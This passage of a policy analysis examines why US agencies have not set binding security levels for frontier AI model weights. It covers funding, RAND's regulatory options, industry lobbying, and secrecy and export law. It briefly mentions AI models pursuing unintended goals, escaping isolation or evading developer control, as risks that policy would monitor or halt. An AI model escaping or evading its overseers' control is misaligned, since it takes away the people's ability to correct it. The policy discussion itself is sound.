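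The Force's leaders can use some tools more easily than others. Ferguson could use the FTC's power over deceptive claims, Michael could press for SL3 in the Pentagon's security framework, and Kupor could help agencies hire specialists. But none of the four leaders runs the Commerce Department, which contains NIST, CAISI and BIS, or the Department of Homeland Security, which contains CISA. The Force would need Commerce's help to write the levels or to use export licenses, the two most useful things the government can do without new legislation.

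Clayton compared the oversight he has in mind to risk models in finance, which firms developed in discussion with the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The comparison omits that those regulators had statutory authority, so a bank had to deal with an examiner even if it disliked the discussion.

### Staff and money

A body with the right powers would still need people who understand both AI and security. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress put NIST's previous annual appropriation at $1.85 billion, including $55 million for AI work, of which $10 million was for CAISI. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, puts the center's total for fiscal year 2026 at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. The institute budgets about $350,000 a year for each technical specialist,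 including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 specialists if the center bought nothing else, such as computing power.

The administration asked for $27 million for CAISI for fiscal year 2027, very close to what the institute thinks a limited version of the center would cost. The institute says that version could not actively protect AI companies' intellectual property from security threats. It estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million to do everything the AI Action Plan asks of it, a figure that does not include regulating anyone.

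CISA is much larger, but it has been shrinking. By press counts, about a thousand people left in 2025, close to a third of its workforce. The president's budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut about another $707 million from the agency, which had roughly $2.9 billion in 2024, according to GovExec's *Cuts hit CISA, NIST and IRS in Trump's FY27 budget* (2026), though Congress may well refuse. The Institute for Progress also notes that CISA still had no access to Anthropic's Mythos model weeks after its release, even though the agency's job includes defending the infrastructure that Mythos could attack.

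The SL3 rule would need few inspectors because there are so few frontier developers. If the government assigned, for illustration, five specialists full time to each of twelve companies, it would need 60 people. At the institute's rate, they would cost $21 million a year, about three percent of the proposed cut to CISA. The federal government could afford that, but finding the specialists would be harder because AI companies compete for them and can pay far more. For SL4 and SL5, inspectors would also need access to intelligence about foreign attackers and the skill to imitate their attacks. The NSA has both, and it already tests some defense contractors' networks for free.

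### RAND's four options

Mitch and colleagues sketch four ways to combine authority and capacity. Three are full compliance regimes, and the fourth relies on companies to regulate themselves with government help.

| Option | Who would run it | Who would have to comply | Likely security | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new regulator built from CAISI, under a new statute | Every developer above a risk threshold | High | Heavy |
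| Authorization for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP | Developers that want federal customers | Medium | Moderate |
| Industry certification | A consortium of AI companies | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company, with federal intelligence, testing and staff vetting | Nobody | Low | Light |

Only the first option would bind the hypothetical company. It would sort developers into three tiers by the amount of computation used for training. At 3 × 10^26 operations, the company would fall into the top tier and need a plan for keeping out foreign states. The baseline controls might roughly match SL3, and the stricter standards would target SL3 and SL4. The company would therefore have to do somewhat more than our example rule requires.

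Under the sketch, even developers of models trained with fewer than 10^23 operations would have to meet the baseline controls, though they could certify themselves. If the baseline matched SL3, a small company with a weak model would need rooms with no outside connection or something equally demanding. RAND probably did not intend this, since its study emphasizes keeping requirements in proportion to risk.

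Enforcement would begin with a plan for correcting the problem. The company might have 30 days to get its weights off the laptop. If it did nothing, fines could start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, reaching $160 million after another 30 days. But the study suggests a cap of perhaps two percent of annual revenue, so a company with $2 billion in revenue would pay no more than $40 million. The regulator could also stop the company from training or releasing models, which would probably worry it more than the fines.

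The other options would cover fewer developers but may be easier for them to accept. Under the second, the government could use procurement policy without waiting for a statute, but strict requirements might lead some developers to give up federal customers. An industry consortium would know what is practical and might get more sincere cooperation, but it could do little to a company that refused to join. The RAND team doesn't choose among the four options, but it suggests that officials who expect catastrophic harm should favor government enforcement and that those who expect less serious harm may prefer a lighter approach.

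### Whether weak agencies are a cause or a result

The lack of authority is an obstacle to a binding rule. Export law comes closest to providing that authority, but it would not stop a developer from storing its weights carelessly in the United States. Officials who wanted to require SL3 of every developer would have to ask Congress for the authority or risk repeating the EPA's experience with a much larger industry. But the lack of authority can't explain why NIST has published no voluntary levels.

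The lack of staff looks more like a result of the missing policy than a cause of it. When the administration wanted something done about AI, it usually found people to do it. In Executive Order 14409, the White House gave agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and told the personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists. The Institute for Progress points out that the executive branch could move money to CAISI from a NIST research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70 percent of which is flexible. Raising CAISI's funding from $15 million to $84 million would take about nine percent of the flexible part. That would hurt NIST's other work, but it is clearly possible.

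Congress has had trouble deciding how much to spend on CAISI because it hasn't decided what the agency should do. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed raising CAISI's funding to $100 million while a House committee was considering a bill that would give it more work. FedScoop reports that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know what CAISI would need. The committee's leading Democrat said she would have supported it. A statute that required SL3 would have defined some of the duties Congress needed to budget for.

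Understaffing is a good reason to expect voluntary levels to be late or rough. Someone has to turn RAND's benchmarks into text that an auditor can use, and a center with a few dozen specialists who are already testing new models may put that work off for years. An agency that has lost a third of its staff is also unlikely to volunteer for a new responsibility. But understaffing is a weaker explanation for having no levels at all, because a small team at RAND had already produced a usable first draft that NIST could have started from.

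## Industry objections and what companies now ask for

Officials may have held back from having NIST turn RAND's draft into federal levels because they expected AI companies to oppose it. Companies mainly object that AI rules cost money and time, hurt smaller firms, and help China catch up. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic now ask Congress for binding rules that include some protection for model weights. A company's view of regulation in general is therefore a poor guide to its view of securing weights.

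### Cost and delay

An agency normally has to weigh a major rule's estimated costs against its benefits, so cost can stop a rule before it is published. Companies know far more about their own expenses than the agency does. Congress wrote a similar test into Section 1513, which requires the Pentagon to consider how much its contract requirements would slow AI development.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it would cost a developer to move from SL2 to SL3, or from SL3 to SL4. Without one, the objection is hard to assess, and an official who wants levels has no figure to defend. Some costs, such as an isolated room and staff to watch for intruders, would be roughly the same for any developer. If these came to a hypothetical $50 million a year, they would take 5 percent of a $1 billion research budget and 0.5 percent of a $10 billion one.

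Lost time probably worries the largest developers more. Under SL3, engineers can't read the weights directly, which slows some of their daily work. OpenAI's concern about delay is clear in its blueprint for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). OpenAI accepts a mandatory government test before the release of the most capable models, but only with a deadline. If CAISI missed the deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026) points out that such a rule would bind companies least when CAISI was busiest, in a critical reading of the blueprint written for the Institute for Security and Technology and also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

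A deadline couldn't limit the delay caused by weight security in the same way, because that delay comes from how people work with the weights rather than from waiting for an official. But a company that had already built secure facilities wouldn't have to wait for anyone's permission to release a model.

### Harm to smaller firms

Worry about smaller firms makes politicians suspicious of companies that support rules. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including David Sacks, warn that safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in July that some companies hoped for "regulations to their advantage", according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). When OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen its AI safety law, an expert told Fortune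 (2026) that preventing a catastrophe might be only part of the company's aim. An official who shares this suspicion could treat a large developer's support for security levels as a reason to reject them.

Khan describes audits and government tests as a "tollbooth" that a startup reaches when it tries to join the frontier developers. The burden on startups depends on where the threshold is and who pays, and OpenAI's blueprint specifies neither. Anthropic has proposed a threshold that would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10^25 operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

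That largely answers the objection, but thieves don't care about a company's revenue. Suppose the company from the first section earns $100 million a year and spends $400 million on research. It used 30 times Anthropic's computation threshold, and its model can break into corporate networks, but it would have no duty to protect the weights. A startup may also have much weaker security than Google.

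Companies that publish their weights have a better reason to object. A rule requiring SL3 for every model above a certain capability would in effect ban them from publishing such a model. Lawmakers would need to exempt published weights, which would oddly let a company give away weights that it would otherwise have to secure. OpenAI's blueprint avoids this problem by asking for protection only for "unreleased" weights. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, also insists that safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

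### Losing ground to China

The president has been the most receptive to the argument about China, which he cited when he put off signing Executive Order 14409 in May 2026. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by AI investors and executives, has used the same argument against New York's RAISE Act. The fund claimed that slow, bureaucratic state laws would let China win the race for AI leadership, according to *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025).

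The objection that regulation would slow American companies and help China is weaker against weight security than against most AI rules, because China would also benefit from stealing the weights. Chris Meserole, who runs an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months but now lead by only 4 to 6 (quoted in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*). If strict security slowed a developer by 5 percent, the developer would lose about 0.6 months of progress over a year. If a theft would erase a five-month lead, the security would save more time on average than it lost as long as it cut the yearly chance of theft by more than 12 percentage points.

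The real break-even point may well be higher, since a thief who steals one model still has to learn how to build the next. The calculation also leaves out money. But it shows that a president who cared only about staying ahead of China could reasonably choose stricter security.

Some companies made a similar case to the Trump administration. In its March 2025 submission for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic called for tighter chip controls and "next-generation" security for AI labs and infrastructure (Jones, *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, 2025). OpenAI's proposal that month was closer to a bargain, in which companies would work with the government in return for lighter regulation (Exame, *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA*, 2026). Officials could learn a lot about a company's security through such a bargain, but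 they couldn't order changes.

Microsoft campaigned against the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of chips and some model weights. Jones reports that the company accepted the importance of national security provisions but argued that the rule went "beyond what's needed". The rule capped chip exports to roughly 150 countries, so a company that runs data centers around the world had a strong reason to oppose it, regardless of its views on controlling weights. Amodei called the rule a "less immediate concern" for Anthropic, since it affected companies further up the supply chain.

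Industry opposition may have helped remove the only federal control on model weights, even though the main dispute was about chips. But neither the diffusion rule nor the BIS proposal on quarterly reports set graded security levels for weights, so companies that commented on them had no levels to oppose.

### Lobbying and campaign money

Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI each spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia declared $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). These add up to $5.79 million, but a watchdog group put the total at about $7.5 million. Nvidia uses a different accounting method from the other two, so the ranking is also uncertain. Meta alone spent $5.99 million in the second quarter, according to Axios.

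The companies must also list the subjects they lobbied on. OpenAI's list included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Anthropic's list included a bill on export controls and another on data centers' electricity costs. None of the subjects in these accounts specifically concerns how developers store their weights, though "cybersecurity assessments" could include it.

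Exame warns that such filings don't show whether a company supported or opposed a measure, or whether its spending achieved anything. Spending totals also combine companies that want opposite things. Anthropic's representatives have been promoting a bill to regulate Anthropic, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy nonprofit, complained that all the money was on the side of no regulation. Amba Kak, a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, thinks the companies lobby about as much for government support as against regulation (PYMNTS, *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC*, 2026).

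Leading the Future, a campaign fund, had raised more than $100 million by November 2025, about 17 times what the three companies declared for their record quarter of lobbying. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. The fund launched a multimillion-dollar campaign to defeat Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI now says that it has supported the act, although Brockman donated to the fund opposing its sponsor.

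A member of Congress who saw the campaign against Bores might leave a strict security rule out of a bill. This is hard to test because no vote or filing would record the reason. The RAISE Act also dealt with safety plans, incident reports and the release of dangerous models, so the campaign is weak evidence of how the industry would react to a rule on weights alone.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI would put into law

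By autumn 2026, the two companies had made a total of four proposals for federal rules, and both had also backed antitrust protection for cooperation on security.

| Proposal | Would it require weight security? | Would it set levels? | Who would set the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers | No, but protection would increase with the possible harm | Mostly each developer, perhaps with guidance from an agency |
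| Anthropic's draft bill, reported in October 2026 | Yes, through a "robust" security program | None reported | Not reported |
| OpenAI's blueprint, June 2026 | Yes, for unreleased weights | No | Not specified, though CAISI would write standards for outside assessments |
| OpenAI's call for national rules, September 2026 | Only as "stronger cybersecurity protections" | No | Congress, building on the blueprint |
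| Antitrust bill, July 2026 | No | No | Companies could agree on a standard themselves |

Anthropic (2026) gives the most detail on weight security. Its Advanced AI Framework would require each large developer to run a security program covering its weights, computers and internal development work. The program would have to protect against both outsiders and insiders, and be "scaled to the consequences of compromise". Developers would have to test their defenses regularly, tell a government agency what kinds of problems they found, and report any theft of weights within 15 days of discovering it.

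Scaling security to the consequences is an impact-based method, much like NIST's. A more dangerous model would need more protection, but the developer would have to decide which attackers to defend against. Anthropic mentions sophisticated state actors as a threat but does not ask that developers be required to be able to stop them.

Suppose a company earns enough to be covered by Anthropic's proposal and keeps its weights on an unencrypted laptop. The agency could discover this by requesting the company's security documents. But the civil penalties Anthropic lists are for failing to test models, publish a safety framework or report incidents, not for weak security. A penalty would more clearly apply if the company lied about the laptop or hid a theft. An outside evaluator might also count careless storage as part of the model's risk, because Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes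 how a developer stores its models. That could give the agency grounds to stop further releases.

Anthropic's safety policy recommends SL4 for the industry, but the security section of its proposal for a federal law doesn't mention the level, even though such a law could apply it to every large developer at once. Including SL4 would not have required rigid rules, which Anthropic may have wanted to avoid, because a level defined by the kinds of attackers it must stop leaves each company to choose its controls.

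The draft bill became public on October 16, 2026, when Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing it to members of Congress. Anthropic told Reuters that the bill puts its June framework into legal form (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). A spokesperson said it would require developers to "maintain a robust security programme" (The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the text as an early, private draft, so the details may change.

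Under the bill, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed an imminent danger of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. This is the government's strongest power under the bill, but it has little to do with theft, and halting a release can't bring back a stolen copy. The bill would also bar every other agency from halting a model's development or use, so the NSA couldn't order a developer to stop work even if it found foreign spies inside the company's network.

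OpenAI devotes one sentence of its blueprint to weight security, asking companies to protect unreleased weights with cybersecurity and insider-threat measures. Companies at SL2 and SL4 could both claim to comply. Khan comments at length on the surrounding provisions, including those on audits, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but not on that sentence, perhaps because it seemed uncontroversial.

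Another part of the blueprint comes closer to proposing graded security levels. OpenAI wants CAISI to write standards for outside assessments of the most capable developers and to make "frontier model security" an early priority. Assessors would need a way to compare companies, and RAND's scale would be an obvious candidate. But the assessments would inform policymakers without setting a minimum that developers had to meet.

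In September, Lehane urged Congress to pass mandatory national rules before it adjourned, with companies' obligations proportionate to their models' capabilities and risks. A graded scheme would suit that approach well. But he treated monitoring as the most urgent need, particularly to catch models that pursue a goal in ways people didn't intend as they gain autonomy, use more powerful tools and work for longer periods. Some of the safeguards he listed would also make theft harder. For example, isolating a research system well enough to keep a model from getting out would also make it harder for a thief to send the weights out.

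### Antitrust protection

The companies also want legal permission to cooperate. Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and a joint decision to hold back a product can be illegal even if the companies think it makes the public safer. Meserole testified that the forum's members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, which means copying a model by training another on its answers. They had not discussed how to stop it. The law evidently hasn't prevented all cooperation, since Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three companies were sharing information to detect such copying.

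The US Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, introduced in July 2026, would give companies more freedom to share information and help each other in good faith against a list of AI security risks. These include theft by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, and the bill specifically mentions the copying of model weights. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the training or release of models if they notified the Justice Department first. Writing in Just Security, people who helped shape the bill argue that these protections are urgent and hard to abuse.

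The bill wouldn't require any company to improve its security, but it could help with a problem companies often cite. Google DeepMind thinks SL4 has limited value unless every frontier developer adopts it. Under the bill, five developers could probably agree not to train a model able to automate AI research until all five had reached SL4. The exemption seems to allow this, because the agreement would limit training to reduce the risk of theft. The companies would choose the level themselves, and a careless competitor could refuse to join. The public might never learn the terms, because the bill would keep the notices to the Justice Department secret.

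Congress could also attach conditions to the antitrust exemption. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving the exemption only to companies that regularly publish capable open models. Lawmakers could instead limit it to companies that meet SL3, so that developers would have to secure their own weights before using it.

### Did companies block graded levels?

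There is little sign that industry objections kept graded security levels out of federal policy. A general duty to protect weights is not very controversial. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds something like it in nearly all the state and foreign frameworks it examined, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for one. The draft of the Great American AI Act, a House proposal, called only for studies on the security of weights, according to the American Action Forum. Apparently no bill in Congress would have required frontier developers in general to meet SL3 or SL4, so companies have had no specific requirement to oppose.

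When companies weaken a measure, the dispute usually becomes public, as it did with Executive Order 14409. According to Newsquawk's secondhand account of a Punchbowl report, disagreements with Anthropic put a Senate bill on AI risks on hold, but the account doesn't mention weights. No similar story has emerged about security levels. Section 1513 passed with a strict top tier, though affected companies may still try to weaken the details when the Pentagon writes its rule.

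Industry pressure could still have discouraged officials from proposing levels, especially in 2025, when the administration was eager to remove burdens on AI companies. The companies have also done little to get officials to consider levels. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to RAND's scale in their policies, and if either had asked for SL4 to be put into law, Congress would have had a specific proposal to debate.

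## The fear of rules that work like classification

SL4 and SL5 resemble the rules for protecting government secrets, which may have discouraged officials from adopting any of the levels. If securing weights required security clearances, a developer might have to take many foreign researchers off their work and get permission before publishing. An official who expected this could reasonably conclude that the levels would do more harm than the thefts they prevented.

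### How close the top levels come to classification

President George H. W. Bush created the National Industrial Security Program in 1993 for companies that need classified information to do government work. The table compares the program's main requirements with some of the ones that RAND lists for SL4 and SL5. SL5 also includes every SL4 requirement.

| | SL4 | SL5 | National Industrial Security Program |
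|---|---|---|---|
| People | Advanced insider-threat program, occasional integrity tests | Supervision of everyone near the weights | Government clearance for each person, almost always a US citizen |
| Buildings | Ban on unauthorized devices, mock break-ins | More guards, routine device inspections | Approved safes, vaults or specially built rooms |
| Networks | Security built into hardware, protection of weights while in use | Complete isolation, most communication disabled in hardware | Government-authorized systems for classified work |
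| Checks | Attempts by testers to steal the weights | Active search for unknown flaws | Yearly self-inspection, government assessments |
| Outside influence | Vetting of investors | Software and hardware made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | Review of foreign ownership and control |

The government controls entry to the National Industrial Security Program. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2024), officials decide whether a company is eligible for classified information, and then decide separately whether its employees are. The eCFR, the online edition of the code, even specifies the federal standard for building a vault. A senior manager must certify the company's security to the government every year, according to the trade guide *NISPOM in 2026* (2026), and government assessors check it against binding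 rules.

At SL4 the measures are similar, but the company still owns the weights, vets its own staff and can employ a foreign national it trusts. SL5 comes closer to classification, because RAND calls for protection equivalent to that of top secret intelligence and expects companies to need help from the national security agencies. Taken literally, that would require security clearances. But "equivalent" could also mean equally strong buildings, networks and vetting, without formal clearances or a citizenship test.

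RAND's experts disagreed about how restrictive security had to be. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless a developer reduced access to perhaps the low tens of people. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical. The most controversial measures were those that would most harm productivity, collaboration and company culture, so an official who worried about them would have had some expert support.

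### Laws that reach private information

Ordinary classification would not apply to most developers' weights, because Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The comparison fits three other laws better, which can restrict information that private people develop for themselves.

The Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons as Restricted Data from the moment someone creates it, so people often call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government used the act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article explaining how hydrogen bombs work. The article's writer had no clearance and had relied on public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked the article for about six months, until others published similar material and the government dropped the case. A similar law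 for AI could make every model above a certain capability secret as soon as its training finished. Congress would have to pass that law, since the Atomic Energy Act covers only nuclear information.

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, defense agencies can inspect patent applications. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the patent office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts up to a year, but the government can keep renewing it. About 6,000 were in force in the early 2020s. These orders can apply to inventors who have never worked for the government, but only if they have applied for a patent. A developer could avoid them by keeping its training methods as trade secrets, and it has little reason to seek a patent on a file of weights.

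The third law is the deemed-export rule, which covers sharing controlled technology with foreign nationals inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that letting a foreign employee work directly with weights probably counts as an export. Letting a customer send prompts probably doesn't, because the customer never sees the weights. Published information is exempt, so a company can usually put a research paper online without a license.

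The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can't easily read. A developer might argue that weights are much the same. If that were right, its foreign staff could handle them freely. No general export control on weights is in force, so the rule would matter only if BIS wrote a new control or sent a company a letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

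### A laboratory with 90 foreign researchers

Suppose a laboratory employs 200 researchers: 110 American citizens, 30 foreign nationals with permanent residence, and 60 on work visas, including 20 from China. Twenty of the researchers handle the raw weights, which is the most people RAND would allow to make copies at SL3. They come from each group in proportion, so 11 are citizens, three are permanent residents, and six hold visas, including two from China. The laboratory publishes papers but never its weights.

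| Legal model | Access to raw weights | Other research | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearances for those who handle weights | Nine of the 20 lose it | Little change | Little change |
| Restricted Data for weights and model design | Nine of the 20 lose it | All 90 noncitizens lose access to design work | Government review before publication |
| Patent secrecy orders | No change | Limits on discussing an invention under an order | No publication of that invention |
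| Deemed exports, with weights controlled | Six people need licenses | Little change | No change |

The main harm from requiring clearances is the loss of experienced people. *NISPOM in 2026* gives the price of a top secret clearance investigation as $6,240, so clearing 20 people would cost $124,800, and the government normally pays for its contractors. The laboratory would have much more trouble replacing nine specialists with citizens who have the same skills and then waiting, perhaps for months, while the government investigates them.

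An AI version of Restricted Data would do the most damage, because the nuclear version covers design as well as finished weapons. If the AI version also covered design, the laboratory would lose 45 percent of its researchers from its central work, would have to hire almost entirely among citizens, and could no longer decide for itself what to publish. A professor who independently discovered the same training method would face the same restrictions.

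The deemed-export rule would affect fewer people but could still change hiring. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) explains that each license application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work until the government decides. Some exceptions cover citizens of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese nationals. The laboratory might stop considering Chinese applicants for jobs that involve raw weights.

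The effect on the whole industry is harder to estimate. According to Just Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Many of them must be citizens or permanent residents by now, so a nationality rule would exclude a smaller share, but that share could still be large.

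The June 12 letter briefly put Anthropic's foreign staff under such a rule. A second letter exempted them on June 26, but only for Mythos 5, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). Some of the people who built Fable 5 may therefore have needed a license to use it until the end of the month.

### Who has voiced the fear

The best-known complaint came from the investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm later helped fund Leading the Future. On Bari Weiss's podcast in December 2024, he said Biden officials had told him that the government classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War and could do the same to the mathematics behind AI. The claim rests largely on his own account. It also concerns control over research, which is much broader than protecting a file of model weights.

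In 2026 the worry was mostly about foreign staff. Just Security warns that policies that make companies unwilling to hire foreign researchers "will push talent abroad". On June 15, three days after the letter to Anthropic, Hoefer (2026) raised a related concern in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, that a series of orders to particular companies can come to work like a general rule before any public debate. Anthropic had objected on different grounds on the day of the letter, citing weak evidence and the lack of a fair process in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also supported giving the government a legal power to block unsafe releases.

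These people could not have adopted or rejected security levels. President Trump, who could have, wrote in Executive Order 14409 that the country refuses to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" (White House), a general objection that doesn't mention secrecy. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, seemed untroubled by restricting foreign nationals. He told a House committee in July 2026 that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through an interagency review or needed one, according to S&P Global (2026).

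One report suggests that the fear did influence a decision. Just Security cites reporting by The Information that administration officials had considered barring foreign employees from frontier models, and that industry pressure kept the idea out of the June executive order. If that is right, companies blocked a rule much like the one in the example. But they were resisting a ban based on nationality, and the report doesn't mention security levels.

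None of these officials was explaining a decision against security levels for weights, so there is little evidence that fear of classification stopped anyone with the power to adopt them, though someone may have had that fear without saying so publicly.

### Published weights and free speech

The Biden administration considered restrictions on weights most fully in a July 2024 report on models whose weights are published. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, wrote the report, which Executive Order 14110 had called for. In a chapter on policy options, *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, NTIA considered bans on wide distribution, export controls and staged releases, and compared them with monitoring the risks and promoting openness.

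NTIA found that restrictions on publishing model weights might keep dangerous models from terrorists and slow rival countries. They could also hamper safety research by outsiders and "force investment and talent to relocate to more permissive jurisdictions", and they would achieve less if other countries kept publishing similar models. The agency recommended monitoring the risks and did not call for restrictions at that time. Concern for open research therefore influenced federal policy in 2024 on whether developers may give weights away. But when a company has already chosen to keep its weights private, protecting them from theft takes nothing from outside researchers.

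Some commenters told NTIA that the First Amendment protects publishing weights. The Abundance Institute, a think tank, compared weights to object code, because both communicate information to a computer, and concluded that people who want to publish them have "a protected speech interest". Others pointed to cases on encryption software. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, challenged the requirement that he get an export license to publish an encryption program. An appeals court panel ruled in 1999 that source code could be protected speech and that the licensing system violated the First Amendment. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the decision is a weak precedent.

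The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in April 2024 that the First Amendment provides no general right to distribute weights. A programmer can learn how source code works by reading it, but can learn almost nothing by reading a list of billions of numbers. Still, researchers study published weights to find out how models work, and a court might take that into account.

The free-speech objection is much stronger against a publication ban than against a security level. Requiring a developer to encrypt weights it has chosen to keep private doesn't restrict what the developer can say. The objection would apply if the rule also covered developers that want to publish their weights, which is another reason to exempt them. It would be strongest against an AI version of Restricted Data, because the government would be suppressing ideas as well as files.

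The courts may not settle these questions soon. On June 23, Legion Legaltech sued over the June letter, arguing in part that Fable 5 and its outputs are informational materials that the government can't restrict under its sanctions powers, according to Harvard Law Review. The government lifted the controls a week later, which may leave a judge with little to decide.

### Protecting a file without hiding research

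Supporters of security levels can reply that securing the weights doesn't stop a developer from discussing how it trained them. Most researchers don't need to open the weights file, because they can use the model through the restricted interfaces RAND recommends. In the example, 180 of the 200 researchers could work this way, whatever their nationality.

Such interfaces would also help with export law. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release, so a foreign researcher who only sends instructions through the interface probably wouldn't need a license for the weights. But Just Security points out that a model's answers can themselves be controlled technology, particularly in tests of whether it can help with weapons. The laboratory might have to exclude some foreign staff from those tests, but not from the rest of its research.

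RAND's later work on algorithmic insights (the techniques and know-how behind AI progress) supports this separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker. They suggest that a company might protect its weights at SL4 while keeping its insights at ISL2, which is mostly ordinary good practice. Protecting weights at SL4 therefore does not require keeping research secret.

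But the same study shows why a government might extend security rules beyond the weights. An insight can exist in code, documents, messages and many people's memories at once, and some of the most valuable are short enough to explain in casual conversation. The 20 experts RAND consulted rated spying through people as highly feasible even for amateurs. At ISL4 and ISL5, a company might need isolated facilities, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers' travel and communication. RAND expects security to conflict with productivity more here than it does for weights, because the restrictions affect more of people's daily work.

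Stolen know-how can also be worth more than a stolen model. By the study's figures, better algorithms and more computing together make training runs roughly 15 times as powerful each year, so a stolen model is soon outdated. A thief with enough chips and engineers could use a stolen training method to build many models. Stolen weights can also reveal some of these methods.

How much the government would want to protect therefore depends on its aim. Protecting the weights does most of what is needed to keep a dangerous model from criminals, because a gang that steals a training method still can't afford to train a frontier model. But it leaves unprotected much of what China needs to catch up. President Trump's officials talk mostly about staying ahead of China, so researchers have some reason to fear that SL4 for weights would lead to secrecy about methods.

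### Vetting without clearances

A company can also vet its staff strictly without government clearances. Defense contractors and chip companies have long used technology control plans, which specify who may see controlled technology and on what conditions. Just Security proposes that AI developers adapt these plans. Most employees would only have their immigration status checked and their names screened against government lists. People who test unreleased models for dangerous abilities would face questions about their foreign contacts, and the few who can move raw weights would get the most rigorous checks. A Chinese researcher with no worrying ties could pass checks that an American with large debts and a secret foreign income might fail.

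State law could make it harder for companies to vet applicants. In California, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant generally has to disclose the investigation and let the applicant request the report. A witness told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, since they can't share a counterintelligence assessment with a possible spy. NSPM-11 offers willing companies help with vetting, which could solve part of the problem because the government could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation.

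Some federal security rules are already graded and don't require clearances for every employee. FedRAMP has low, moderate and high levels for cloud services, and the rules for chemical plants and the power grid also matched protection to risk. These examples are most convincing as precedents for SL1 to SL3. SL4 requires much more than FedRAMP High, and SL5 is meant to stop the top-priority operations of a leading state, which none of these regimes tries to do. At that level a government might well insist on clearances, at least for the people who can copy the weights.

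Fear of classification is therefore a plausible reason to hesitate over SL5, and perhaps SL4. It is a much weaker reason for NIST to withhold guidance on SL1 to SL3, which a company could follow with its existing staff. Congress modeled the top tier in Section 1513 on classified systems, so the resemblance did not deter it.

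## Whether the levels are ready to be written into a rule

A binding rule, unlike voluntary guidance, needs an inspector who can tell whether a company has reached the required security level. Regulators may not have written one because they have no reliable way to check compliance. If so, the levels are too immature to enforce, even if they are useful for describing what good security should achieve.

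### RAND's own caveats

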